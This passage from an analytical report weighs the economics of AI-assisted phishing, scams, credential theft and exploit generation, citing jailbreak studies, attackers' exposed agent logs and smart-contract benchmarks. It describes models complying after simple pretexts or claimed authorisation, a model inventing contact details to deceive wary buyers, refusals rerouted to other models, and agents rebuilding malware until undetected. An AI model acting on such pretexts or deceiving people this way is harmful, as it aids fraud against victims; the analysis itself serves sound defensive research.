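The models never refused to research a target. They refused to write anything described as phishing, but these refusals were easy to get around. This is hard to fix because a good phishing email can be word for word the same as a good marketing email, with only the sender's intention differing. A model that refused to write convincing emails about gift cards or research jobs would also refuse many honest customers.

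The 2024 study also includes the fixed cost, *F* in the break-even formula. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building such a tool takes 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. With a middling guess at how many clicks lead to money, the attacker recovers this after emailing 10,213 people. That assumes a 54% click rate, which was measured on volunteers who had signed up for emails and told the researchers what they studied. At a click rate of 5.8%, as in the test campaigns that companies run on their own staff, the same calculation gives about 365,000 people. Coding agents have presumably made the tool much cheaper to build since then, which would lower the number.

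### The test on older volunteers

In 2025 Fred Heiding worked with Reuters to study phishing from the chatbot that writes the message to the person who reads it. Carrier Management (2025) carries the Reuters report, and *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) is the academic version.

Reuters reporters asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to write emails that would defraud older people. Most refused when the request made the purpose plain, but all six complied after mild pressure or a simple pretext. Claude and Gemini still refused when given one pretext that worked on ChatGPT and Meta AI, and only the other four chatbots wrote fake tax demands and bank alerts. Refusals were also inconsistent. Grok declined to write an email asking pensioners for their life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later when a reporter made the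 same request in a new chat.

Heiding and Lermen ran a more systematic test, sending 40 prompts in four styles to each of six models. Claude and GPT-5 complied least. The other four each complied with at least 70% of the prompts in at least one style. Reuters nevertheless had little trouble getting GPT-5 to comply, probably because a reporter can insist, while the test sent each prompt only once. All six developers have since released newer models.

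The reporters read several dozen emails and, as a criminal would, picked the nine that seemed most likely to fool someone. They left out Gemini's emails because they had too few volunteers to test six chatbots. The volunteers were 108 members of two seniors' groups in California who had agreed to take part in a study about email. Each got one to three of the emails.

Twelve of the volunteers clicked, which is 11% of the people and 4.5% of the 268 emails. With numbers this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 18% of people because of sampling error alone. The volunteers also knew they were in an email study, which may have made them careful and lowered the rate, but they saw only the most persuasive messages, which would tend to raise it.

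Five of the nine emails drew clicks: two written by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude. Nobody clicked on the emails written by ChatGPT or DeepSeek, but this doesn't show that those models are worse at deception. ChatGPT's emails were sent only 33 times, and if each had the average 4.5% chance of a click, there was a 22% chance that none would be clicked.

### What a click is worth

None of the twelve lost money, because the link led to a page explaining the study. The least known part of the chain is what would have happened to them in a real attack. One of them, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had given his card details to a real phisher the previous Christmas after an email about a delivery fee, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

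Heiding and colleagues found no estimate they believed of how often a click leads to a payment. They instead used marketing data on how often a visit to a legitimate business's website leads to a sale. The median rate is 2.35%, and industry averages run from 0.6% to 7.9%. They valued a successful phish at $136, based on an industry estimate. A click is then worth about $3.20, with a range of $0.82 to $10.74.

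Even the lowest of these values covers the 25 cents that a GPT-4 email needs to break even according to the 2023 study, and even the highest falls short of the $13.30 needed for a handmade one. The conclusion that AI makes phishing profitable therefore holds despite a lot of uncertainty about the last step, but the size of the profit depends heavily on that step. An attacker must email between 2,859 and 54,123 people to recover the cost of the automated tool, depending on which marketing figure one uses, and the calculation leaves out the work of turning a click into money.

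Official figures help estimate how much a successful scam is worth, but not how often scams succeed. *New FBI report shows internet crimes continued to soar in 2025* (Strozniak, 2026) reports that the FBI received 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2025, with losses of $215 million, or about $1,100 per complaint. The average is far higher for scams that take longer, such as investment scams. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) gives the number of complaints about investment scams, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives the losses. The totals for online fraud come from HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

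| Complaints to the FBI, 2025 | Number | Reported losses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $215 million | $1,100 |
| Online fraud of all kinds | about 453,000 | $17.7 billion | $39,000 |
| Investment scams | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,000 |

These averages are a poor guide to what the typical victim loses. A few huge losses raise them, and people who lose $40 to a fake delivery fee seldom report it to the FBI. Some phishing complaints probably involve no loss, while money later stolen with a phished password may be counted under another type of crime. The true total is certainly higher than the reported one because, as AARP points out, much fraud goes unreported.

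For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mention AI. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million. The bureau warns that these figures may be too low, which makes sense because a victim usually can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote the messages.

### Scams that need a conversation

The most lucrative scams depend on long conversations. In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. Criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia run these scams from guarded compounds, largely with trafficked workers. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in the compounds, from forced labourers to managers.

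In one division of about 300 people, 87% did nothing but find targets and chat with them, mostly from scripts. Senior staff took over to extract the money. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI said they used ChatGPT daily to translate, polish their tone and draft replies. None knew of a compound that had automated the whole scam, and the main reason they gave was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

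Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could do the chatting. For a week, 22 volunteers each texted two partners they thought were human. One was a person, and the other was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with delays and typing errors added. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers, while the human partners persuaded 18%. The volunteers also trusted the agent more.

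The sample was small, and the humans were university staff with six hours' training, so the result doesn't show that a model would beat a professional scammer. The two partners also recommended different apps. Still, a model can keep up the deception for a week. Three standard moderation filters flagged none of the romance-baiting dialogues, because nearly every message in such a scam is just friendly conversation.

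*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on models' willingness to run scams. Squire tested a scam common on second-hand marketplaces, in which someone offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire told ten current models to play the seller and get a fee of $70, or $35 now and $35 later. The same model played the buyer, with one of four personalities, from trusting to wary. Each model had 30 conversations with each buyer, 1,200 in all.

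The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the conversations, or 61%, usually by the third turn. Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation. Grok refused all 120 times. Meta's Muse often broke off to warn the buyer, and Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed to be paid on delivery, which protects the buyer without the model having to refuse. Only the wary buyers, who wanted to know who the seller was, usually didn't pay in advance. They paid in 21% of the conversations in which the model played the seller. Several models persuaded some of these buyers by inventing a name or phone number. Kimi, an open-weight Chinese model, invented a number for 16 wary buyers, and all 16 paid.

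The 61% doesn't measure how many people would pay, because Squire's buyers were models instructed to want the furniture and to pay once satisfied. It isn't a jailbreak success rate either, because Squire used no jailbreak and never told the selling models that the furniture would not arrive. A model could reasonably believe it was working for an honest, if pushy, seller, and one reasoned that it did "intend to deliver". In 133 conversations, though, the model recognised a possible scam and still took the money.

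A real scammer can leave out the same detail. Refusal training relies on what the model is told, but the crime happens, if at all, after the chat ends. The same approach may work for phone scams. Squire cites a 2024 project by Fang and colleagues in which voice agents carried out common phone scams from start to finish.

### One template or 10,000 conversations

Suppose an attacker wants to reach 10,000 people. They could get one email from a model and send it to all of them, have the model write 10,000 different emails so that spam filters have no repeated text to recognise, or have it hold 10,000 conversations.

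At the older volunteers' click rate of 4.5% and $3.20 per click, each email brings in 14.4 cents, or 13.4 cents after the one cent that Heiding and colleagues allow for sending it. If one person in a hundred pays Squire's $35 deposit, each conversation brings in 35 cents, though nobody has measured the real share. Writing an email costs 0.3 cents. A conversation costs at most half a cent, the upper limit that Squire found per payment for the seller's side on four of the cheaper models. Replacing an account costs $5, as in the earlier example.

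| | One template | 10,000 different emails | 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable outputs needed | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000, each several messages long |
| Income per usable output | $1,340 | 13.4 cents | 35 cents |
| Break-even success rate without bans | 0.0002% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Break-even rate if one attempt in ten costs an account | 0.04% | never pays | never pays |

With the template, the attacker could lose an account on every attempt and still profit from a success rate of 0.4%. No developer gets the success rate close to that low for a request as ordinary as a charity email. In the other two designs, each account has to last long enough to cover its price, which takes about 38 emails or 15 conversations even if the model always complies. If the model refuses half of the conversations, the attacker needs 29 of them instead of 15.

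The income figures are generous because they assume every email arrives. If only one in a hundred got past the filters, 10,000 emails would earn about $14 and cost $100 to send, so the scheme would lose money however helpful the model was.

Longer scams give the developer fewer extra chances to stop them than their length suggests, because a model's refusals aren't independent from one message to the next. If they were, a model that complied with 99% of messages would get through a three-message chat 97% of the time but a 500-message romance scam less than 1% of the time. In practice, Grok gave 110 of its 120 refusals in its first message, while most of the other models continued to the end. A refusal halfway through may not end the scam, since the scammer can write that reply themselves or paste the chat into another model. A ban disrupts the scammer more, because it also affects the other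 conversations on that account.

### What refusals and bans still achieve

The claim that refusals barely matter looks right for template fraud, as it did for Storm's adverts. Open-weight models write adequate scam emails, though some do it better than others. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, the small Gemma-7B took about two seconds per message and had the lowest success rate of the open models, at 60%. Someone who doesn't want to set up a model can rent WormGPT 4, an unrestricted model sold to criminals, for $50 a month, according to Techzine.

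Refusals and bans raise the cost of interactive fraud for an attacker tied to one company's model, as the table shows, because the attacker needs the model throughout the scam. But few attackers are tied to one company's model. In Squire's test, the models that obtained payment most often were mainly open-weight, and a developer can't ban anyone from a model they have downloaded. Kimi obtained payment in 99 of 120 conversations, against 25 for Opus 5.5. A scammer can therefore get around Opus's caution by choosing Kimi.

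Criminals don't always make that choice. The compound workers used ChatGPT, mostly through VPNs that hid their location, and their bosses had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. The bosses evidently thought an American model was worth some trouble. OpenAI's bans can make ChatGPT more trouble than it is worth, but the syndicate would then switch models, and further bans would not affect it.

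Scammers can also hire people to chat. At the ten cents per conversation that Kang and colleagues estimated for cheap human labour, the furniture scam breaks even when one person in 350 pays the $35. With a model at half a cent per conversation, one in 7,000 is enough. The model's uplift is largest for scams that bring in too little to pay a human to chat but enough to pay for a model. The same break-even constraint limits Nigerian prince scams, and the model loosens it by a factor of 20.

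It is harder to reconcile with the insiders' claim that trafficked workers cost less than a model. Timing may explain part of the difference, since they spoke in 2024 and 2025 and model prices have since fallen. A romance scam that lasts for weeks also uses far more text than a three-turn chat about patio furniture, and the syndicates had already built the compounds. If model prices keep falling, cheaper labor will no longer be a reason not to automate.

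Account bans are least effective against the most damaging scams. Suppose a romance scam takes 500 messages per target and an account is banned every ten messages, which would be extraordinarily strict. If each replacement account costs $5, the bans add $250 per target. The FBI reports an average loss of $118,000 per investment-scam complaint. At that average, scammers who kept all the money would cover the cost of the bans if about one target in 470 fell for the scam.

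Small scams are more vulnerable, both to AI companies and to others such as marketplaces. Squire notes that a furniture scam also needs a marketplace listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money. According to Gressel and colleagues, scam compounds often paid $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a single social media or dating profile. If a marketplace account cost $70 and each conversation brought in 35 cents, the account would have to last for about 200 conversations to break even. If the marketplace closed it sooner, the scam would lose money whichever model the scammer used.

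## How criminals obtain and use AI models

The calculations for spam and fraud were based on three assumptions: an attempt costs a cent or two, a banned account costs $5 to replace, and an attacker who is refused can go elsewhere. Attackers' own records and developers' reports on banned accounts now make it possible to check these assumptions.

### What attackers' logs contain

AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini log the user's prompts on the computer they run on. Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-intelligence group, collected many of these logs from attackers who had exposed them online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Most of the attackers were using closed models, which run on the developer's servers, even though they could have downloaded an open-weight one.

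Criminals used the models to write malicious software, run larger operations and look for flaws in other people's systems. One person who knew little about programming had a model write software for flooding websites with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions to run it on. Another, who knew a lot about bulk email but little about code, had a model build and operate a mailing platform for tens of millions of addresses. A French-speaking attacker turned public research on React2Shell, a critical flaw in web software, into a program that stole passwords and keys. The program collected data from 54 of the 9,180 servers on its target list, or 0.6%.

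Much of the work was poor. The mailing platform failed an email authentication check throughout the recorded period, so Gmail began to slow its messages down, and the model spent a large share of the sessions repairing its own earlier changes. A Portuguese-speaking tester had a model try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none of them worked. A Chinese-speaking operator's assistant took more than 4,200 actions over two sessions. It found a way to watch recordings from live-camera services without an account, but then failed to take over a server. A test that counts compliance would score nearly all of this as success for the attacker, although much of the output was unusable.

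Skilled attackers did much better. Cisco Talos describes a toolkit called Hephaestus that autonomously carries out an intrusion from start to finish. Its operators broke into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and the models they used rarely refused.

### How often refusals mattered

Cisco Talos found no sophisticated jailbreaks in the logs. Most of the time the attacker claimed to have permission, and the model accepted this without proof. There is no overall refusal rate, so we can't calculate a value of *p* for the break-even formula. But *F*, the cost of finding a jailbreak, was small for these attackers because finding one took about as much effort as typing a sentence.

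When models did refuse, the refusal often came too late or didn't last. The model that wrote the flooding software objected repeatedly, but only after delivering a working version. The model behind the mailing platform called the plan "phishing-adjacent", then dropped its objection after one unverified claim about where the addresses came from. A Spanish-speaking attacker targeting cryptocurrency apps on Telegram argued at length with one model, gave up, and switched to an uncensored one. That model did the work without refusing, and in at least one case copied an app's database of more than 1,300 users.

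The late refusals still create work for the owner of the televisions. Someone who can't read the code has to go back to the model for every repair and persuade it to help each time. An expert can take the first working version and maintain it alone. Refusals therefore hinder beginners more than experts, who are most able to do damage.

Beginners also met more refusals. People who asked a model to find "critical bugs" in a company's systems, with no sign that they had been hired to do so, were often told to provide proof of authorisation. A researcher whose files listed the permitted targets of a real bug-bounty programme (a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws) had no trouble. Refusals should work roughly this way, but an attacker can write such a file too. Nick Biasini of Cisco told Axios that the models are "in a tough spot" because some people do this research for a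 living.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group that used free accounts to build spying tools. If each try had an independent 10% chance of success, the group would have needed an average of ten tries per success, worth 20 cents at 2 cents each. Claude refused less consistently when the individual requests looked harmless, so the group could often avoid needing that many tries.

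These logs come from people careless enough to leave them exposed, so they omit careful attackers and anyone who used a chatbot's website and left nothing on a server. People who gave up after the first refusal are probably missing too, because they would have left little worth collecting. Their absence would make refusals look less effective than they are. Cisco Talos also chose its cases to show a range of activity, and an attacker's server can hold evidence of crimes in which AI played no known part. One archive documented a cryptocurrency-mining operation with up to 582 hijacked machines, but its chats don't connect the AI to the mining software.

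A second set of logs fits the same pattern. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* reports that the security firm OpenAnalysis searched a compromised server and recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions in which an attacker had presented real break-ins as authorised testing. These logs also came from an attacker's exposed server, so they may have the same bias.

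### Routes to a model and what they cost

| Route | Price | What happens after a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Own subscription | from about $20 a month | The attacker needs a new account |
| Stolen account | about $15 in an older report | The attacker buys another |
| Resold access | 5–15% of the official price at one seller, 40–60% off at another | The seller switches to another account |
| Uncensored service, such as WormGPT 4 | $50 a month | Depends on the model behind it |
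| Open-weight model | free, plus computing | No developer can ban the user |

The $20 figure comes from Fixed Intel, which also gives reasons for buying an account ready-made: some buyers want many accounts at once, and others live in countries such as Russia or Iran where they can't easily pay for one. Some criminals are ordinary customers. An episode of Cisco's podcast about attackers who argue with AI bears the title Beers with Talos' *I Pay You $200 a Month!*

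Other criminals use stolen accounts, a practice security researchers call LLMjacking or token jacking. The thief needs only an API key, a long password that lets a program use a model and bill the owner, or a session token, which keeps a user logged in. Stolen accounts seem plentiful. TechRadar's *Hackers are selling stolen GenAI accounts on the Dark Web*, the older report in the table, put sales at more than 400 account credentials a day. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, analysed a file released on Telegram in August 2026 with data from 5,871 infected computers. The file contained thousands of unexpired session tokens for AI and other technology companies, and dozens of valid API keys.

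The owner of a stolen key pays for whatever the thief uses. Unit 42, the incident-response team of Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which thieves fed a stolen key into a resale service within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone noticed. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 and a testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits. An attacker with a stolen key pays nothing for queries, and investigators who trace the activity will find the key's owner first.

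Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139, filed in January 2025, shows how such a business can divide the work. Microsoft says some members built tools for abusing AI services, others adapted and sold them at various prices, and customers used them to make images that the services prohibit. One tool, de3u, used stolen keys to Microsoft's cloud to generate images with OpenAI's DALL-E and had features for getting past the content filters, so customers needed neither an account nor a jailbreak of their own. A tool like this spreads the fixed cost *F* over the outputs of all its customers.

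Not all resellers steal the access they sell. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a site called Poison Claude, which had 881 users and charged 5–15% of the official price. The site said it could charge so little because it bought cloud accounts that came with free credit. At the time, Amazon was offering new customers $100 of credit, and another $100 for completing some tasks.

These resale prices give a rough check on the assumption that an account costs $5. At 5–15% of the official price, a reseller earns $5 to $15 from $100 of credit, and has to pay less than that for the account to make a profit. The $5 assumption is therefore about right for accounts that nobody checks closely. A request that officially costs 2 cents costs the reseller's customer 0.1 to 0.3 cents, which already covers the reseller's losses from bans. But most of these customers are probably developers who want cheap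 access, and a reseller who served only criminals would lose accounts faster and have to charge more.

Prices vary a lot between sellers. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a site that sold stolen access to more than 30 AI providers at 40–60% off. Sysdig reports that the people behind it scanned the internet for unprotected AI systems and checked how good the access was before selling it.

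Buyers can't be sure what they are getting. One seller offered Okta's researchers a "created" account for $40, claiming it would outlast a hacked one, but the offer was a scam. According to Anthropic, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude but gave customers a different model, and its software stole their Claude logins for resale. Even an honest reseller can read every prompt. These risks make resold access less attractive, and for an attacker with something to hide, they may outweigh the discount.

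Sellers of "uncensored" AI have misled buyers too. Claremont Graduate University (2025) reported that many underground products only added a jailbreak to the customer's request and passed it on to OpenAI. The developer can disable such a product by banning the seller or blocking the jailbreak, but it can't do that to a service built on an open-weight model.

Open-weight models are the cheapest option and the easiest to jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute found them 15 times easier to compromise than closed models. Yet most of the attackers in the Cisco logs used closed models, presumably because these were better at the work and it took only one sentence to get around a refusal. The Spanish-speaking attacker switched models only after refusals had become a real nuisance. If developers made refusals harder to get around, more attackers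 would probably switch too, and the gain in safety would be the difference in quality between the closed model and its replacement.

### What bans and identity checks add

The earlier worked example assumed that the attacker loses an account in one attempt out of ten. Judging by Anthropic's figures, that rate is probably too high, at least for traffic that looks ordinary. The best counts are for Chinese AI companies that Anthropic says used fake accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Xiaomi sent about 400,000 requests through 1,500 accounts, or about 267 per account. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 through 5,380 accounts, or about 56 per account.

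If every one of those accounts had been banned and each cost $5, bans would have added 2 cents per request for Xiaomi and 9 cents for Moonshot, compared with 50 cents in the worked example. The scheme with 100 victims per output would then break even at a success rate of 0.4% to 1.1%, instead of 5.2%. Criminals who ask for openly harmful things should lose accounts sooner than companies that ask for help with code, so the cost bans add for them probably lies between these figures and the worked example's.

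Identity checks raise the price of an account. Okta reports that in April 2026 Anthropic began asking some new users for a government-issued ID and a live selfie. Scam compounds paid at least $70 for a profile's identity documents. If a Claude account cost that much and lasted as long as Moonshot's or Xiaomi's did, replacing banned accounts would add between 26 cents and $1.25 to the cost of each request. Even the lower figure is more than the 13.4 cents a personalised phishing email brought in. A $70 account price would also put resellers who rely on $100 of free credit out of business.

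Sign-up checks don't stop someone who takes over an account after its owner has passed them. A stolen session token lets a thief use the account without a password or second factor. Stricter sign-up checks would therefore make stolen accounts more valuable. The most useful defence against stolen accounts is to detect when a session moves to a different computer. Some providers now log the user out and remove the saved payment card when they see signs of a hijack, which limits both misuse and charges.

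Bans also have to come before the attacker has finished. Some of the operations that Anthropic reports disrupting between December 2025 and August 2026 ran for weeks. People Anthropic suspects of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations used stolen keys for a month and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

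AI agents did nearly all the work in one of the extortion cases, in which the attackers broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They stole more than a terabyte of data from another victim, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force a payment. An account costs very little compared with what such attacks could earn. A Russian-speaking extortionist wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. If one victim in a hundred paid $1.5 million, each attack would earn $15,000 on average, enough to buy 3,000 replacement accounts at $5 each.

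Spies don't need to make a profit. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and kept rebuilding it until they didn't. How badly a ban disrupts a group like this depends on how much of the operation relies on that one model and how soon the group can get back in.

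In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. Some of these scientists were working on ways to make a virus more dangerous. The operator was back within days. The platform also automatically sent a competitor's model any requests that Claude would refuse, so its users could move to the next-best alternative without noticing. When a platform reroutes every refusal to another company's model, a user's chance of getting help depends on the most permissive model the platform offers.

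### Are skilled attackers saving their best jailbreaks?

An attacker who has a good jailbreak but isn't using it would not show up in the exposed logs or the developers' reports. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay published on Substack, argues that there may be many such attackers. They can benefit from waiting because using a jailbreak makes the developer more likely to discover and block it, while next year's model will be able to do more for anyone who can still get past its safeguards.

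The essay puts this into a small model. A jailbreak has a half-life of *h* months, meaning that its chance of still working halves every *h* months. The value of misusing a model grows by one unit each time AI capability doubles, which takes τ months. If using the jailbreak today is worth 1, the expected value of using it after Δ months is

*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor shrinks with time and the second grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

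Δ = *h*/ln 2 − τ

or no wait at all if that is negative. Since *h*/ln 2 is the jailbreak's average lifetime, the rule is to wait whenever the jailbreak should last longer, on average, than one doubling of capability. For τ the essay takes 4.3 months, the rate at which the testing organisation METR finds that the length of task AI can complete is doubling.

| Half-life | Best wait | Chance it still works then | Expected value (using it now = 1) |
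|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | none | – | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

If a jailbreak has a half-life of six months, waiting raises the expected value by only about a fifth, a small gain for someone who needs money now. The essay's formula treats a dollar next year as worth the same as a dollar today. If the attacker discounts future money by 10% a month, because of impatience or the risk of arrest, the best wait for a jailbreak with a 12-month half-life falls from 13 months to about two. Most criminals probably can't wait as long as intelligence agencies can.

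Nobody knows how long a good private jailbreak typically keeps working. The essay compares jailbreaks to secret software exploits, which typically survive for about five years by one estimate it cites. But an exploit targets a program that may hardly change in that time, whereas a jailbreak has to keep working each time the developer replaces the model. On the other hand, attackers in 2026 were still getting results by simply claiming to have permission, which is a widely known method.

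That finding weakens the argument when it is applied to everyday cybercrime. Saving a jailbreak makes sense only if using it would lead the developer to block it, and the essay acknowledges that this may be false for some models. If the developer doesn't block it, the attacker can use it today and use it again next year. An attacker who gets what they want with a simple claim also doesn't need anything better. The argument is more convincing for the best-guarded models and the most heavily blocked subjects, where working jailbreaks are scarce and developers respond quickly.

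Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and credits their safeguards. This explanation has some support, because the Chinese company Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, gave up, and moved to an older Claude model and a rival American one whose safeguards it judged to be weaker. But Zhipu's move also shows that attackers may avoid a model because others are easier to misuse. Fable was also available for only part of the period covered, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

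Suppose someone thinks a model's safeguards are equally likely to be strong or weak. A quiet few months are 95% likely if the safeguards are strong, but might still be 70% likely if they are weak, because attackers are using other models or waiting for a better one. After the quiet period, this person should raise their probability that the safeguards are strong from 50% to only about 58%. The 95% and 70% figures are guesses, but the update stays small as long as attackers have good reasons to avoid a model with weak safeguards.

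When a powerful new jailbreak appears in real attacks, the developer could get better evidence by testing it on older models. If it would have worked a year earlier, somebody may have been saving it, or they may have only just found it. Dated files from a seized computer could show which. A burst of strong jailbreaks soon after the release of a much more capable model would also support the essay, especially if they came from people who had never attacked the older models. The Cisco logs contain no sign of a stockpile, but anyone careful enough to keep one would probably not have left their logs exposed.

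## Finding and exploiting software flaws for money

Extortionists and data thieves first have to get into someone else's computers, and the most common way in is a software flaw. Tenable (2026), summarising Verizon's yearly study, reports that 31% of data breaches began with attackers exploiting one. Finding flaws and writing exploits used to take scarce experts, and the cost of their time determined which software was worth attacking, but language models are changing that cost.

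### Little-used software

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, a May 2025 paper led by Nicholas Carlini, calculates an attacker's return by subtracting the upfront cost of an attack from the profit on all its victims. It estimates that an attacker who spends $1,000 upfront needs several thousand potential victims to expect any profit, but would need only a few dozen if a language model cut that cost to $10.

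Little-used software has therefore been safe mainly because nobody could make money by attacking it. Honest researchers have ignored it too, since small projects pay no rewards for reported flaws and bring little recognition. As a result, even flaws that are easy to find can go unnoticed for years.

The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It flagged 54 as vulnerable. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw.

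At that cost, an attacker would have to make 9 cents per user from an extension with 1,000 users just to break even. Someone would also have to weed out the false alarms, since there were 18 flagged extensions for every serious flaw. If an expert who charges $100 an hour spent 15 minutes on each, the checking would add $450 and raise the break-even income to 54 cents per user. The model also couldn't yet produce working exploits, so a person would have had to write them. The researchers noted that large companies paid an average of only $501 for reports of this type of flaw, and concluded that attacking such small programs was very unlikely to be profitable.

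### Reading the stolen data

The other way to make an attack more valuable is to earn more from each victim. Ransomware locks every victim's files because nearly everyone wants their files back. A particular victim might pay far more to keep one email secret, but finding that email used to require paying someone to read the whole mailbox.

The researchers tested this on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. An ordinary scanning tool found about 300 passwords for $1.50, but nearly a third of its hits were wrong. A language model found more than 600, and under 5% of its hits were wrong, but it cost $60 to $100. The researchers estimated that the model was more profitable if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

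Finding blackmail material took a stronger model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out from one employee's emails that he was having an affair with a colleague, which no keyword search would have shown. Running it on all the mailboxes would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, or $20 per mailbox, the attacker would have had to get the full $3,000 from this one man to break even if the affair was the only valuable secret. A search for financial documents among a million images from the web did worse, finding 12 real ones at about a cent per image searched, or more than $800 per document found.

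Refusals made almost no difference to the cost. In another test, on scanned government files, the researchers used a simple pretext to get a model to extract personal information. The model still refused 1,067 images out of about 84,000 pages. The researchers didn't bother to try anything stronger. An attacker who processes data in bulk loses only that share of the takings, here 1.3%. The model's mistakes reduce the takings in the same way.

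The researchers judged several of these attacks too expensive to run widely in 2025 but expected falling prices to change that. A small OpenAI model was already better than the original GPT-4 at finding the Enron passwords, at less than a hundredth of the price. Models have since become able to write and test exploits too, which removes much of the human labour from the extension example. The best evidence on whether such attacks are now profitable comes from software that itself holds money.

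### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds cryptocurrency and pays it out according to its code. If the code has a flaw, an attacker can sometimes withdraw the money. In November 2025, someone took more than $120 million from a trading application called Balancer by exploiting a rounding error. Researchers can copy a blockchain's state and run an exploit against the copy to measure how much money it would steal.

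In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) built an agent that reads a smart contract, writes an exploit, runs it on a copy of the blockchain and revises it up to four times. They tested it with six models on 36 contracts that attackers had already exploited in the real world. The agent produced working exploits for 26 of them, worth $9.33 million, and the experiment cost $335.

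No attacker would get that return, because an attacker doesn't know in advance which contracts have a flaw. One contract also supplied $8.59 million of the total. Gervais and Zhou therefore modelled a search through contracts that are mostly sound. Suppose a share ρ of contracts have an exploitable flaw worth *V*, a scan costs *c*, and an attacker and a defender with the same tool are equally likely to find the flaw first. The attacker's expected profit per scan is

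ρ*V*/2 − *c*

If one contract in 1,000 is flawed and each scan costs $3, the attacker breaks even when the average flaw is worth $6,000. The defender in this model is an outsider who reports flaws for a reward of 10% of the money at risk, so the defender breaks even only at $60,000. The gap also widens over time, because a $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 more scans, while the $10,000 reward for reporting the same flaw pays for about 3,300.

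Both thresholds are somewhat too low, because they rest on the assumption that either the attacker or the defender always finds the flaw. OpenAI's o3-pro, the strongest AI model in the experiment, succeeded in only 54% of its runs, even on contracts with a known flaw. At that rate, the attacker's threshold rises to between about $7,600 and $11,100, depending on how often both sides miss the same flaws.

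The comparison is also less bleak for a contract's owner, who stands to lose the full amount and can scan before launch, when there is no race. If the scan finds a flaw that somebody would otherwise have exploited, the owner breaks even at $3,000, half the attacker's figure. But the owner has to be attentive and then fix the flaw. In *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the best agent on each task exploited 43.7% of the contracts but repaired only 23.4%.

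### Profit per scan

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, ran the search that Gervais and Zhou had modelled. Their December 2025 benchmark, SCONE-bench, scores a model by how much simulated money it steals. They argue that attackers care more about this amount than about the share of contracts a model breaks. For example, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both exploited the same flaw in one contract, and the two attacks would count equally in an attack success rate. But GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by using the flaw on more pools of money.

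Attackers had already robbed all 405 contracts in the benchmark, so the researchers ran a separate test on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. They selected these from 9.4 million contracts, keeping those with published code, recent trading and at least $1,000 in available funds. GPT-5 found two new flaws.

| GPT-5 on 2,849 contracts | Total | Per scan |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated takings | $3,694 | $1.30 |
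| Cost of running the model | $3,476 | $1.22 |
| Profit | $218 | 7.7 cents |

Each exploit therefore cost $1,738 to find and earned $1,847. Almost all of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing.

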